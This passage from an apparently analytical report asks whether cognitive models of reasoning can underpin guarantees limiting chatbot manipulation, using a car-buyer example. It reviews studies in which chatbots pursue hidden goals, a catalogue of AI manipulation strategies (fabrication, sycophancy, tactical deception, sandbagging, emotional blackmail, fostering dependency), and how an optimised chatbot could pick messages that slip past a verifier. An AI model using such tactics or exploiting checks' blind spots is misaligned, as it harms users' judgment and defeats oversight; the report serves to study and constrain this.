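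Sampling models supply part of the link that Grundmann finds missing. If breakdowns come to mind about as often as they happen, then how often the buyer imagines them is evidence of how common they are. But this works only while nobody else is choosing what comes to mind. A habit that does well on average can still mislead her in a conversation designed to exploit it, so the defence fails for the motorway message, where the chatbot supplies the starting point. The defence does better with the 90-page report, which she may be right to skip.

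Whether a message that works through good reasoning can undermine reason depends on what "undermine" means. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) distinguishes several meanings. One is interfering directly with people's reasoning, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Another is exploiting an existing flaw in someone's reasoning, as a doctor does when he uses framing to get a patient to refuse a treatment. In a wider sense, someone undermines your reason if he stops it from guiding you to what there is in fact reason to do, whatever you currently believe and want.

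Parmer's example of a grocer shows why this choice matters. The grocer puts snacks with high profit margins by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, near the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough by their own standards, though they could keep looking if they saw a reason to. Their reasoning is sound by those standards, but they leave with worse snacks than they could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the same ambiguity in theories that define manipulation as interference with a person's response to reasons. Such theories need to specify whether they mean objective reasons, reasons as the person sees them, or what is rational for the person's environment, among other options. Under a resource-rational standard, the effort of looking further is a reason to stop, so the grocer's layout will tend not to count as manipulation.

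Parmer nevertheless considers the grocer's conduct manipulative, because the grocer uses his customers' good reasoning for his own ends. The plan works better when customers are content with how they choose, because they have no wish to reconsider. Parmer concludes that the customers are still guiding themselves and that the grocer undermines their autonomy in some other way, which Parmer leaves for future work to identify.

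Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't always bypass or undermine reason. He gives cases in which nobody's reasoning suffers on any of his definitions. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months winning your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told you was true, and you were right to believe it. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along, because he cared only whether his reasons would persuade you, not whether they were good.

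In another of Gorin's cases, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, and wins. This example is weaker, since many people would call it ordinary politics. But the man with the planned lie is hard to dismiss, and one counterexample is enough to defeat the seller's defence, even where the buyer reasons perfectly. The seller may still have done nothing terrible. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as easing someone's insecurities to help a conversation along.

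None of the four rules would detect the man with the planned lie, because he leaves you with exactly the beliefs the evidence supports. But they would flag a friend who mentions a motorway breakdown without thinking and raises the buyer's estimate to 45%. An effect-based specification limits a kind of influence that overlaps with manipulation, so calling it a ban on manipulation would be an overstatement.

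Parmer's condition that people must be able to set a shortcut aside suggests one more made-up rule, which comes closer to the method. Let d be a true statement of how the system chose the message and why:

|B(x, m, N) − B(x, m and d, N)| ≤ τ

For the buyer, d might be "This chatbot works for a rival dealer and sends the same line about every car." If learning this lowers her estimate from 45% to 20%, the message worked only because she didn't know where it came from, and it breaks the rule. Selected facts would usually break the rule too, because her estimate would change once she learned that the chatbot had held back the unfavourable document. The grocer could apply the same test by putting up a sign about his profit margins and seeing whether customers still took the first snack.

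But the test assumes that people can use the disclosure. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether seeing a reason to do otherwise stops a nudge from working, and Asch's participants went along with the group even though they could see the lines. If the buyer stays at 45% after learning how the chatbot works because she can't undo the message's effect, the message still satisfies the rule.

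## What limited computation does not explain, and what a catalogue of heuristics adds

The car buyer may hold a belief for reasons that have little to do with how long she thinks. She may be frightened, she may have grown fond of the chatbot that advises her, or her whole family may trust the same make of car. A catalogue of heuristics can include all of these influences, while sampling and resource-rational models mostly leave them out. Lieder and Griffiths describe the interaction between emotion and thinking as a frontier for research.

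### The case for a list

A researcher can add an entry to the catalogue with evidence that a tactic works, without a theory of why. For example, psychologists have several competing explanations of the conjunction fallacy, but the entry "people often judge a detailed story more probable than a plain one" is correct whichever explanation is right. A researcher can also delete a mistaken entry and keep the rest, whereas if the Bayesian sampler is wrong, every prediction that a verifier derived from it is in doubt.

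A list is also easy to use, because a developer can search transcripts for false deadlines without estimating how many mental samples anyone draws. Two papers from 2026 show how well this works.

### Eight cues and 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. After consulting outside experts, they chose eight cues to look for: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other people and institutions, making users doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

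The study's 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement and rated their view of it from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five rounds to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues in half of these conversations, and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in the other half. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could back it with part of their bonus.

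The table covers the people who started out on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot, and shows how many changed sides.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to use the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbot's responses contained a cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. The increase made no clear difference to how many people changed sides, so a developer who removed every listed cue from those conversations might leave most of the chatbot's effect in place. The cues may have mattered more in the health conversations, where the chatbot told to use them clearly changed more minds than the one that wasn't.

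People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's view if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about other sources. These are correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. Still, they give us reason not to assume that a tactic works because it is on a list. Effect sizes may also vary by country, since participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

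Recognising a cue can also be hard. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count cues, and its accuracy fell from 95% on clear examples labelled by experts to 57% on borderline cases labelled by other people.

### Fifteen strategies and three models

*CogManip* has a longer list, which draws on research into gaslighting, sycophancy and strategy games. Thirteen language models each held 1,000 four-round conversations with GPT-4o, which played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on fifteen strategies.

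The benchmark doesn't connect its strategies to models of the person. The last column of the table adds this connection, based on how each strategy seems mainly to work. This sorting is original to this report, and some placements are debatable.

| Strategy | What the AI does | Simplest model that represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invents facts or figures | Ideal observer |
| Authority faking | Invents or exaggerates its expertise or outside backing | Ideal observer |
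| Fact denial | Denies something the user remembers | Ideal observer |
| Sycophantic answers | Reinforces a judgment it knows to be wrong | Ideal observer |
| Bluffing | Exaggerates its abilities or its certainty | Ideal observer |
| Tactical deception | Appears to share the user's goals while pursuing others | Ideal observer |
| Strategic sandbagging | Poses as neutral while steering towards a conclusion | Ideal observer |
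| Doubling down | Defends a refuted claim with new sophistry | Sampling or resource-rational |
| Obfuscation | Redefines terms and avoids a clear judgment | Sampling or resource-rational |
| False urgency | Invents a deadline or a shortage | Sampling or resource-rational |
| Feint and bait | Gives way on a side issue to distract from the main one | Sampling or resource-rational |
| Perspectival subversion | Blames a real problem on the user's sensitivity or selfishness | Neither |
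| Sycophantic feedback | Wins trust through flattery and excessive empathy | Neither |
| Dependency | Suggests that the user can rely only on the AI | Neither |
| Emotional blackmail | Threatens bad consequences to force a compromise | Neither |

The first seven strategies give the user false evidence or a false impression of the AI. They can mislead even an exact reasoner, as sycophancy misled the naive user who took the chatbot to be impartial. The next four exploit limited time, effort or attention. For example, a false deadline makes the buyer stop after fewer mental samples, so whatever the chatbot mentioned first influences her answer more. The last four rely largely on shame, affection, attachment and fear.

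The boundary between what limited computation explains and what it does not is rough. Flattery sometimes counts as evidence. The theory that extreme outcomes come to mind too often explains part of a threat's effect, but not the target's wish to placate whoever is making it.

By this count, limited computation explains four strategies beyond the seven that an ideal-observer model already explains. It does not explain emotional blackmail or dependency, the two strategies most strongly associated with the simulated user giving in. Their scores correlated at −0.81 and −0.73 with a measure of how well the user resisted. However, the same judge scored both the strategies and the resistance, and GPT-4o played the user under instructions that gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted the user's weaknesses, so real people may respond differently.

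### Where a list runs out

Many entries overlap. Tactical deception and strategic sandbagging both involve hiding the AI's aims, and a threat that *CogManip* classes as emotional blackmail could be an appeal to fear under DeepMind's definitions. *CogManip* instructs its judge to identify as many strategies as possible in each round, so a single sentence can raise several scores. If a limit were set on the total score, the same influence would then count toward it more than once.

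A catalogue entry also rarely gives the distance a belief will move, which a verifier needs to know if the limit is five percentage points. Lieder and Griffiths object that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation and what will result.

Combinations make this harder. Fifteen strategies form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, and a catalogue with a separate entry for each strategy gives no rule for combining their effects. *CogManip* examined pairs and found that the most harmful ones tended to be rare. But a correlation for a pair doesn't show whether the two tactics together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

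A list covers only the tactics that someone has added to it. If a chatbot asks the buyer how likely "a cracked casing or any other gearbox fault" is, it isn't using any of the fifteen strategies. A sampling model can still predict that the question will change her estimate, but whether the estimate rises or falls depends on which faults she thinks of together.

Some lists of heuristics include opposite effects. Anchoring leaves people's estimates too close to a number they have just considered. Zhu and colleagues point out that in nearly identical tasks, such as judging the direction of moving dots, estimates end up too far from the number, which psychologists call repulsion. It would be a mistake for a catalogue to assign anchoring to general knowledge and repulsion to perception. According to *The samplr package*, Spicer, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn found both effects with both kinds of question.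 Numbers far from the true value attracted estimates, and numbers close to it repelled them.

A person who samples in small steps can show both effects. Suppose someone has to say whether a jar holds more or fewer than 25 sweets, and then how many it holds. She starts at 25 and changes her guess by one at a time. Once she is three away, she feels sure which side the answer is on and stops. If she has moved upwards, she says "more" and estimates 28. If the jar holds 26 sweets, her estimate is too far from 25, and if it holds 40, her estimate is too close. (This example is invented and much cruder than the published models.)

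A chatbot that asks the buyer whether a repair will cost more than £800 could therefore push her estimate either way. The question may raise it if she would have said £850, and lower it if she would have said £2,000. A catalogue could now use the experimental results to add a condition to both entries, the distance between the figure in the question and her own estimate. The sampling model's advantage is that this condition follows from how she reaches her answer, so it may also apply to questions that nobody has tested.

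Another sampling model, in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, connects anchoring with perseveration, the tendency to repeat one's last answer. In this model, a person who draws few samples perseverates if she starts from her previous belief, and anchors if someone else supplies the starting point.

### Evidence that strengthens what it contradicts

Drawing too few samples can explain why someone revises a belief too little or too much, but it is harder to see how it could explain a revision in the wrong direction. Eric Mandelbaum, Isabel Won, Steven Gross and Chaz Firestone raised this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's paper. Their main example is belief polarization, in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief.

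In a 1975 experiment by Batson, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news article. It reported that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted the Bible was a fraud. Believers who rejected the article kept the same level of belief, while those who accepted it came to believe more strongly. Mandelbaum and his colleagues argue that people respond this way to protect beliefs central to their identity. A shortage of time or memory wouldn't explain the stronger belief, and neither would distrust of the source, since these readers had accepted the report.

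They add an example from perception, the size-weight illusion. People who lift a 250-gram box, and then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes of the same size, report that the single box feels heavier. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a simple Bayesian model reproduces this. In the model, a person estimates an object's volume and density separately, shifts both estimates towards what she expects of objects in general, and multiplies them. The shifts can make her estimate for the single box higher than her estimate for all three.

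Their shorter reply on polarization is that researchers have already published several rational analyses of it. They cite Jern, Chang and Kemp's *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) and Cook and Lewandowsky's *Rational Irrationality*, which uses networks of linked beliefs to model how people's views on climate change move apart.

### How exact reasoners can move apart

Jern and colleagues consider two people who agree on how evidence arises and differ only in their prior beliefs. If the evidence depends on the disputed hypothesis alone, both people must shift their beliefs in the same direction. If it also depends on something else they disagree about, their beliefs can shift in opposite directions.

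Suppose a dealer's chatbot tells two buyers that a gearbox is sound. Both think that an honest chatbot would say this about 90% of sound gearboxes and 30% of faulty ones. They also think that a crooked one would do the reverse, because it offers reassurance mainly when there is something to hide. Anna gives the chatbot an 80% chance of being honest, and Ben gives it 20%. For Anna, the probability of hearing this message is

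if the gearbox is sound: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

if the gearbox is faulty: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

For Ben, the two figures are the other way round. If Anna starts with a 20% belief that the gearbox is faulty, she falls to 12%. If Ben starts at 60%, he rises to 74%. Both have applied Bayes' rule exactly. (The buyers are invented.)

Jern and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret a classic experiment from 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deters crime and another that found it doesn't, and both groups became more confident in their original view. This can be rational if participants expect researchers to find what those researchers want to find, and if each group thinks most experts disagree with its view. A supporter then discounts the study that found no deterrence as the usual bias and gives more weight to the one that found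 deterrence, while an opponent does the reverse.

This shows that polarization isn't always irrational, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. This kind of explanation depends on whether people held the background beliefs it assumes. A researcher who can choose those beliefs afterwards has much the same freedom as one who can choose how much effort a model assigns to thinking. Batson's believers are especially hard to explain this way, because an explanation based on distrust doesn't fit readers who accepted the article.

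Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, tested what limited computation does when polarization is the correct response. In a task adapted from Jern and colleagues, 314 people judged which of two types of disease a patient had. Each type had two variants. A test named the right variant 70% of the time, and two tests gave conflicting results. For one group, the result pointing to the less common type named that type's rarer variant, so it was more likely to be the mistaken result. An exact reasoner in this group would lower the probability of that type from 35% to 17%. The other group saw the opposite disease rates, and an exact reasoner given the same results would raise the probability of the same type from 65% to 83%.

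People tended to move in the right direction. In the polarization condition, 44.8% became more confident of their initial view, compared with 30.5% in a control condition. But their average certainty rose no more than in the control condition. A particle filter with only two hypotheses fitted their answers moderately better than an exact reasoner did. Here, limited computation made people polarize less than they should have.

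*Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) gives conditions under which people can polarize when processing information takes effort. Even then, polarization is less likely than not. Together, these results suggest that limited computation can contribute to polarization but is a poor general explanation of it.

Gelpí and colleagues also modelled motivated reasoning, in which a person wants a particular hypothesis to be true. In their model, hypotheses the person likes come to mind more often than they otherwise would. From two studies, they concluded that motivation may affect which existing information people consider relevant more than it affects how they evaluate new evidence in isolation. A sampling model can therefore include motivation, but limited time and memory don't explain why a person wants to believe something. A researcher has to find out separately what each person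 wants to be true, and a catalogue that covers identity and group loyalty would at least suggest possible motives.

### Polarization that people can see coming

Researchers have also studied how much political disagreement exact reasoning can explain. *Change My View?* (2026) describes models by Freeborn in which rational people with different worldviews see the same evidence and split into factions, and more evidence can entrench the split. In *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), Danenberg proves that public information can drive exact reasoners towards opposite extremes on every issue at once. But he also proves that some stronger forms of polarization, which involve more than people's beliefs on each issue taken separately, are inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

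A more basic difficulty is that people can often predict which way their views will go. Someone who moves to a town where nearly everyone votes the same way can guess what she will think in five years. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* points out that an ideal observer never expects her belief to move in a particular direction. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that differences in background beliefs or trust don't remove the problem, so the explanation offered by Jern and colleagues can't cover these cases. Dorst still thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

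People also choose what to read. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) find it hard to identify an explanation of confirmation bias in models based on noise or sampling, including those of Costello and Watts and of Zhu and colleagues. In their own model, a reader picks the newspaper that gives her the best chance of settling on the correct one of two hypotheses. If she gives each hypothesis a 50% chance, a neutral newspaper is best. The more confident she is in one, the closer the best newspaper is to her own view. The proof uses the mathematics of quantum probability and assumes that the newspapers' reports have no joint probability distribution. It is unclear whether this assumption holds for real newspapers or chatbots.

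Whatever its cause, confirmation bias creates a problem for a limit that applies to one message at a time. A buyer who likes a make of car may choose a chatbot that praises it and stop using one that doesn't. Even if every message she receives stays within the limit, her choice of chatbot can determine what she ends up believing.

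## Whether the model can be known and checked well enough for a guarantee

Suppose a developer has chosen a sampling model of the car buyer and a reference belief, and wants to guarantee that its chatbot keeps her belief within five percentage points of the reference. The guarantee would have to cover untested messages and buyers.

### The form of a guarantee

Let θ stand for everything the model needs to know about a person, including what she believes, which ideas bring others to mind, and how many mental samples she draws. Let M be the set of messages the chatbot may send, and Θ the range of people the developer claims to cover. With r for the reference belief and τ for the tolerance, a made-up guarantee has two parts:

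for every m in M and every θ in Θ: |B(θ, m) − r(θ)| ≤ τ

P(a user's θ is in Θ) ≥ 1 − δ

A verifier could prove the first line, which is a claim about the model, but the second is about real users and needs data. If both hold and the model is right, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of users, no message moves their average judgment beyond the tolerance.

The second line is feasible in principle. If a developer measures 299 randomly chosen users and finds all of them within Θ, it can be 95% confident that Θ covers at least 99% of users. It would need 2,995 users, all within Θ, to claim 99.9% coverage at the same confidence. But this assumes that it can measure each user's θ exactly.

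The first line is difficult because a chatbot can write almost anything. A verifier could check each message just before the chatbot sends it, instead of going through all of M in advance. It would still need a rule for translating text into the model's terms, for example to decide whether the motorway message counts as a mention of "faulty" or as one unusual fault.

### How many samples are enough

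In the two-hypothesis example, the buyer gives the fault a 20% probability. Naming the fault raises her average judgment by about 1.28 / N, where N is the number of samples, so she needs at least 26 samples to keep the increase within 0.05. This minimum depends on the rest of θ. If she thought a fault and a sound gearbox equally likely, ten samples would be enough, and if she thought a fault almost impossible, she would need 40. If she kept the 20% but thought of the other possibility only one time in ten instead of half the time, she would need 128.

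Sundh and colleagues used the variation in each person's repeated answers to estimate how many samples people draw, because that number can't be estimated from average answers. The table compares their estimates with those Zhu and colleagues obtained earlier from the first two experiments by another method.

| Experiment | Group estimate | Median individual | Older method, median |
|---|---|---|---|
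| Icy and frosty weather | 2.7 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Cold, rainy, windy and cloudy weather | 6.7 | 8.3 | 48 |
| New weather questions | 3.1 | 3.0 | |
| Future events | 6.4 | 5.9 | |

The method used to estimate how many samples a person draws can decide whether a message passes. With 48 samples, the motorway message would move the buyer by about 3 points, and with eight, by 16. Sundh and colleagues tried both methods on 100 simulated people who drew between 1 and 250 samples. The older method was off by 20 samples on average, almost always too high, while theirs was off by seven. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* reports fewer than ten samples, whether people hedge or misread their samples, but it also relies on the variation between judgments, so it adds little independent support.

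These estimates assume independent samples, but successive samples in the two-hypothesis example resemble each other. The buyer would need about 5 or 14 of these to get as much information as 2.7 or 6.7 independent samples provide. The motorway message would then move her by 25 or 9 points, so it would still break the limit. A different model, fitted to the photo experiments of Dasgupta and colleagues, gave 110 to 230 samples. A developer therefore can't take a sample count estimated with one model and use it in another.

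### Different people at different moments

Sundh and colleagues, whose participants were mostly students at one British university, expect the number of samples a person draws (N) to vary with culture and age. It may also vary with memory. In *Connecting the sample size of mental sampling with working memory capacity*, Liu had people rank the probabilities of two events and their opposites. Someone who ranks rain above wind should rank "no rain" below "no wind", and someone who draws more samples should get this right more often. People with more working memory got it right more often for very likely and very unlikely events, but not for events near 50%. A memory test might therefore help to estimate N, but it couldn't replace measuring it.

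The same person may also draw fewer samples when she is in a hurry. If each adjustment leaves a fixed share of the bias, the bus experiment by Lieder and colleagues implies that people made roughly half as many adjustments from their own anchors when they were penalised for taking time, and nearly twice as many when they were penalised for errors. Suppose the buyer draws 26 samples in the morning and 13 in the showroom, where a salesman is waiting. The motorway message would meet the limit in the morning but move her by 10 points in the showroom.

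Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, participants sampled outcomes before making a choice. They drew 12.9 samples on average under low time pressure and 8.6 under high, but these came from the experiment, not from memory or imagination. In *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, Yik, Wong and Zeng (2019) asked people to infer someone's feelings from a short description. Time pressure increased anchoring on high numbers but not on low ones. In a preregistered study, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence that people adjust away from an anchor in a single direction. This is stronger evidence against Tversky and Kahneman's original account than against MCMC, which also allows steps back towards the anchor.

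Tiredness is also hard to allow for. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that earlier research found mentally depleted people adjusted less from anchors, but that grogginess after waking at night didn't magnify anchoring.

### One buyer or the worst case

A developer can fit the model to each user or prove the limit for everyone in a range. Fitting is slow. Sundh and colleagues' method used 120 answers per person, which is a lot to ask of someone seeking advice. Richer models are harder to fit because no practical formula gives the probability of a person's answers. *The samplr package* describes the usual workaround, which is to simulate many people and look for those who resemble the real one. In its example, participants recited random heights, and the researchers simulated 10,000 sequences of heights for each of several sampling methods. A classifier trained on these simulations still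 misidentified the sampling method for 28% of the simulated sequences.

Overestimating N, the number of samples the buyer draws, is the dangerous mistake. If the estimate is twice the true number, the message has about twice the predicted effect. An accurate profile is also risky, because a seller could use it to work out which messages would influence the buyer most.

A worst-case limit needs no profile, but it can be very restrictive. The table shows, for the two-hypothesis example with the five-point tolerance, how probable a possibility must be given all the evidence before the chatbot may name it.

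| Fewest samples in the range | Least probable possibility the chatbot may name |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 14 | 41% |
| 26 | 19% |
| 40 | Any |

If the range includes people who draw five samples, the chatbot may name only possibilities that they should already consider about 85% likely. This would rule out many honest warnings, because a chatbot can't give evidence about an improbable fault without naming it. A developer could start with the worst case and narrow the range as it learns about each user, provided the range still covers that user when she is most hurried. The developer could also accept a larger tolerance, which would weaken the guarantee for everyone.

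### When approximation is also too hard

People can't always make up for a poor approximation by thinking longer. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating Bayesian inference is NP-hard for networks of linked beliefs in general, so no method can do it quickly for every network unless a large class of problems believed to be hard is actually easy. A few samples can work well on one problem and fail badly on another, so no fixed number of samples is enough for all of them.

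Icard writes that many Bayesian models in cognitive science provably have no tractable approximation, and that some researchers think this casts doubt on the claim that people are rational. He cites "Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure," by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij. He says the usual response has been to retreat to a notion of bounded rationality.

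A more specific reply is that people solve only restricted problems. The theorem is about the hardest networks, and a buyer weighing seven causes of a noise doesn't face one. Dagum and Luby themselves later found an efficient approximation for networks in which no conditional probability is close to zero. This reply defends everyday reasoning well, but it gives weaker support to a guarantee because the sender helps to choose the problem. A chatbot could tell the buyer a long story in which a dozen claims depend on one another, and her few samples might leave her far from the correct posterior. The guarantee would have to exclude such messages from M.

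If the reference belief is the ideal posterior, the verifier has to compute it and faces the same difficulty. Simulating a person who draws few samples is much easier. For any model whose answers lie between 0 and 100%, about 18,500 simulated answers are enough to estimate the average answer to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, no matter how many beliefs are linked. A rule that compares two simulated judgments, such as the neutral-presentation rule or the more-time rule, is therefore easier to check than the ideal-posterior rule.

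### Persuading someone who responds only roughly well

The nearest existing theory to such a worst-case guarantee comes from work on persuasion. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study a receiver who may take any action that is at most γ worse for her than the best one. They don't specify how she makes her mistakes, so their results hold for every kind of mistake within that bound. They prove that the most a sender can achieve differs from what he could achieve against an exact receiver by at most

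γ / (μ × Δ)

Here μ is the prior probability of the least likely state of the world, and Δ is the least she can lose by choosing wrongly when she knows the state.

In the prosecutor example, 30% of defendants are guilty, so μ is 0.3. If a right verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0, Δ is 1. Suppose the judge's belief is always within five percentage points of the correct posterior. Chen and Lin show that γ is then at most twice that, or 0.1. The prosecutor could get a judge who always held the correct posterior to convict 60% of defendants, so the theorem caps his conviction rate with this less exact judge at 60% + 0.1 / 0.3, or about 93%.

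A direct calculation gives a much lower limit. If this judge's belief can be off by at most five points, then in the worst case she convicts whenever the correct posterior is at least 45%, and the prosecutor can bring 67 of 100 defendants up to that level. Limiting the errors in her belief therefore also limits the effect on her choices. If her belief could be 25 points too high, which is how far the motorway message moved the buyer, a 30% chance of guilt could seem like 55%, and the prosecutor could get everyone convicted without any investigation.

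The theorem also requires every available action to be the best one in some state of the world. Suppose a dealer offers a £5 extra that is worthless whatever the state of the car. An exact buyer never takes it, but one who doesn't mind losing £5 might take it every time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, although a limit on manipulation should stop dealers from selling useless extras.

Chen and Lin assume that the receiver knows how the sender chooses his messages. Their later paper, *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024), considers a receiver who learns from repeated dealings with him. The results depend on how she learns. Suppose that, across all the occasions on which she took a particular action after a particular message, she could have gained almost nothing by switching to some other action every time. Then the sender can't do much better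 than against an exact receiver. But if she favours whatever has worked best on average so far, a sender who changes his behaviour over time can sometimes do significantly better. The limit on the sender also assumes that she has no private information. It fails in some related games when she does, and a chatbot's user nearly always knows things about herself that the chatbot doesn't.

In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) study a sender who wants the plan that does best when the receiver errs in the way that is worst for the sender. They prove that no efficient method finds this plan exactly in general unless P = NP, the same unlikely condition as in Dagum and Luby's theorem. Efficient methods do exist when there are few states or few actions, and a somewhat slower method gets close to the best plan in every case. The hardness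 result therefore gives the buyer little protection, because the buyer chooses between only two actions and a seller's chatbot doesn't need the exact optimum.

None of these theorems describes a person who draws mental samples, and neither does Yachbes and Tardos's guarantee, which treats the user as an ideal observer. Chen and Lin's framework can include such a person by allowing her to make a larger mistake with some small probability, but their bound is of little use when she draws few samples. For example, a judge who imagines independent cases, drawn from the correct posterior, and goes with the majority would need about 1,300 of them before the theorem could be used to show that the prosecutor's best result is within 20 points of 60%.

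A calculation for this particular judge is more informative. If she imagines five cases, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that raises the probability of guilt to 72%, and he gets only 36 of 100 defendants convicted. As with the stubborn judge, he has to supply better evidence because she makes errors, and she gets 86 verdicts right instead of 70. If he can also plant guilt as one of her five samples, he gets 41 convictions. So a sampling model can give a much tighter limit than a theorem that allows for every kind of mistake, provided the judge reasons this way.

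### Searching for the model's mistakes

A model that is accurate for most messages may fail for the ones a system chooses. In Yang and Zhang's example, a third of a seller's apples are good, and a buyer wants an apple only if it is more likely good than bad. The seller promises to label every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones "probably good", and sells about two thirds of his stock. But if the buyer thinks that only 32% of the apples are good, she never buys. The seller's best plan under the model leaves her belief just above the point at which she would buy, so a small error in the model of her beliefs can reverse the result.

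*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies the same problem with receivers who learn the sender's policy from past rounds. The sender may lose more when the messages leave receivers close to changing their minds. A system of safety alerts optimised for people who were still learning used fewer signals and made the best action more distinct.

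When the model is used to limit manipulation, the user bears the consequences of errors of this kind. Suppose the limit is a shift of five points, and a developer optimises a chatbot to have the largest permitted effect. The chatbot will choose messages for which the model predicts a shift of exactly five points. If the model's predictions are as likely to be too low as too high, half of these messages will break the limit.

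The problem is worse if the chatbot learns from real sales while the model only checks its messages. Suppose it can choose among 100 wordings. The model predicts a shift of two points for each of them, and the true effects are spread around two points with a standard deviation of three. About five in six of the wordings meet the limit. But the most effective one will move the buyer by about 9.5 points on average, and with 1,000 wordings to choose from, by about 11.7. (The numbers are invented, but the weak predictions that Shen and colleagues found suggest that large errors are realistic.)

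This is why the guarantee has to hold for every message and not just on average. A developer could require a safety margin, but one wide enough for 1,000 wordings would exceed the five-point tolerance, so no message would pass. Giving the chatbot fewer wordings to choose from would help. So would the training method of Farquhar and colleagues, which stops rewarding a system for effects it achieves by changing a person's beliefs. A chatbot trained this way has no incentive to find messages whose effects the model mispredicts, so a random sample of its conversations is a much better test of the model.
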